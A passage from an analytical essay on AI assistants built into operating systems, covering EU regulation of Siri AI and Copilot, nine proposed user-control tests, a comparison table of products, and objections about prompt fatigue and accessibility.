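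Apple's release of Siri AI on the Mac in Europe weakens its argument that rival assistants would be too dangerous to have alongside Siri AI. *Siri AI en Europe* (Lefebvre, 2026) explains that Europeans can use it on the Mac because the DMA's gatekeeper rules do not apply to macOS. But macOS lets outside programs do far more than iOS does, as Pixel Envy points out. Apple could reply that phones hold more intimate data and that iPhone owners expect tighter limits. Both points are true, but they are differences of degree.

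In July, iClarified's *Apple CEO Tim Cook Holds 'Constructive' Talks With EU* (2026) reported that Cook had met Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief. The meeting brought no quick agreement. In October, the Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman estimated that the delay would last at least five more months, according to van Genabith's *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* (2026). Gurman also thought Apple was using the delay to put pressure on Brussels. Aymeric's *Siri AI* (2026) notes that by then the assistant was already answering in French on European Macs.

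Microsoft has held features back more quietly. Microsoft's *Copilot on Windows* (2025) announced a test of Copilot Actions for testers worldwide except in the EEA. heise online's *Agent Workspace* observed that this is common for early AI features. Copilot Vision, which lets Copilot see what is on the screen, started in the United States, and Microsoft promised to bring it next to "more non-European countries". It is unclear which European rule, if any, was the obstacle. Windows falls under the DMA, so Microsoft may have wanted to avoid opening an unfinished feature to rivals, but the GDPR is an equally plausible reason.

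Recall is an example of complying with European law by adding a feature. Users in the EEA can export their snapshots to other companies' apps and websites, and they need a code to decrypt the files. This gives them more control over their archive, but it also creates a copy outside the enclave, and the safety of that copy depends on whoever receives it.

### Nine tests

European law leaves significant gaps. The GDPR may not cover a recording that never leaves the user's computer, and the DMA mostly concerns which companies get access. The nine tests below are stricter than either law in some respects. They draw on what the companies' principles have in common and on what went wrong in the products and experiments.

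1. **Off until chosen.** The assistant does nothing with a person's data until that person, and not merely someone else who uses or manages the device, turns it on.
2. **Separate grants for seeing, storing and acting.** Agreeing to one does not mean agreeing to the others.
3. **Limits and expiry.** The user can confine the assistant to particular apps, folders or tasks, and permission runs out.
4. **An indicator the assistant cannot hide.** The operating system shows when the assistant is watching or working.
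5. **A readable log.** An ordinary user can find out afterwards what the assistant accessed, changed and sent, and can tell its actions from her own.
6. **Stop and undo.** She can halt it at once and reverse whatever is reversible.
7. **A complete "off".** Turning the assistant off also deals with the data it has collected, lasts through updates and works in every edition of the system.
8. **Exclusion by apps.** A developer can keep the assistant out of an app without breaking screenshots or screen readers.
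9. **Claims that outsiders can check.** Independent researchers can test the company's main promises without relying on its word.

A company could meet the first test with one line of code, while the fifth and ninth take years of engineering. Their importance also varies from person to person. Someone who lives with an abusive partner may care most about the indicator, while a lawyer may care most about what happens to stored data.

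| Test | Recall | Windows agents | Gemini | Doubao | Siri AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Off until chosen | Met | Partly | Partly | Met | Met |
| 2. Separate grants | Met | Not met | Partly | Partly | Not met |
| 3. Limits and expiry | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| 4. Indicator | Met | Unknown | Met | Unknown | Unknown |
| 5. Readable log | Partly | Partly | Partly | Unknown | Partly |
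| 6. Stop and undo | Met | Partly | Partly | Unknown | Unknown |
| 7. Complete "off" | Partly | Not met | Not met | Unknown | Partly |
| 8. Exclusion by apps | Partly | Partly | Partly | Met | Met |
| 9. Outside checks | Partly | Partly | Not met | Not met | Partly |

The ratings describe the products at the end of 2026, or at the latest date with public information. "Windows agents" means the agent workspace, connectors and the Settings agent. Gemini's rating for the indicator covers screen automation but not the suggestions it prepares in the background. Doubao's ratings are for the second phone and are based largely on ByteDance's descriptions. "Unknown" means that public documents do not settle the question, and that lack of information is itself a fault in a product that can read private messages.

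Recall comes out best in the table. It does less than the others, since it never acts, and public anger in 2024 forced Microsoft to rebuild it before release. The table measures control, not danger. A user can decide when Recall records, see that it is recording and delete the result, but malware can still take the whole archive after she signs in.

Windows agents fail the second test because permission to read the six folders also lets them change the contents. On the third test, a tester can attach a single folder to a request for Copilot Actions, which tells Copilot what to work on but does not block its access to the other folders. Undo works only in one small area. Microsoft's *Windows 11 is the home for AI on the PC* (2025) says that users can reverse any change they make through the Settings agent, but they cannot unsend an email.

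Siri AI fails the second test for a different reason. Its Excluded Apps list blocks reading and acting together. This is convenient for a user who wants neither, but she cannot let Siri read her calendar while forbidding it to change appointments. Apple is well ahead of the others on outside checks, but those checks cover only Private Cloud Compute.

Doubao and Siri AI both meet the eighth test, although neither lets the user override a developer's refusal.

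No product fully meets the third or the fifth test. The log would be the quicker of the two to fix, because the system already needs the details of an assistant's actions to carry them out.

### Would strict tests make assistants worse?

These tests need not cause prompt fatigue. Only the first three need to involve questions, and narrower permission can mean fewer of them. A system that prompted the user at every step of the restaurant errand would interrupt her six times. Under these tests, she could approve reading Ana's chat and the calendar for this task, then tap one button to book and another to send the message. She would make three decisions, and for the last two she would see exactly what was about to happen.

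Expiry on a fixed schedule is harder to defend on this point. If permission for five apps ran out every week, a daily user would face 260 renewals a year and would soon approve them without reading them. It would be better to end permission when the task ends, or when the app has gone unused for some time. Android has withdrawn permissions from unused apps since version 11, and few people seem to have minded.

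Narrowing an assistant's permissions makes it less useful, as the tests of CSAgent showed, and some features cannot work with narrow permissions. For example, an assistant that offers a flight number before anyone asks has to read the user's email in advance. If such features are off by default, many people who would have liked them will never try them.

The tests still allow a user to grant broad and lasting access if she wants a tool that needs it. They rule out making broad access the only option, as Windows does with its six folders. A persistent notice, a log, a complete off switch and published code do not reduce what an assistant can do.

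The objection on behalf of disabled people deserves the most attention, because strict rules could take away something they need. For a person who cannot use her hands, an agent that operates apps may be the only practical way to order a taxi or pay a bill alone. Each confirmation takes her more effort than it takes other people. If her bank blocks agents, she may in effect lose access to its services. An icon that shows when an assistant is working is useless to a blind person unless the system can announce it.

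Good design can solve some of this. The operating system can accept confirmation by voice or through a switch device, and it can read the log aloud. It has to make sure the answer came from the person and not from the agent acting for her, which is difficult when both use the same accessibility service. A fingerprint or face check would solve that for many people, but not everyone.

When an app blocks assistants, users who depend on one need a way to override the block. Users should control the override themselves. A user could turn it on for one assistant in one app, such as her bank's, without having to prove a disability to the bank or the phone maker. The override should not be granted to every product that calls itself an accessibility tool, because any assistant could then claim the label, and malware already abuses accessibility services.
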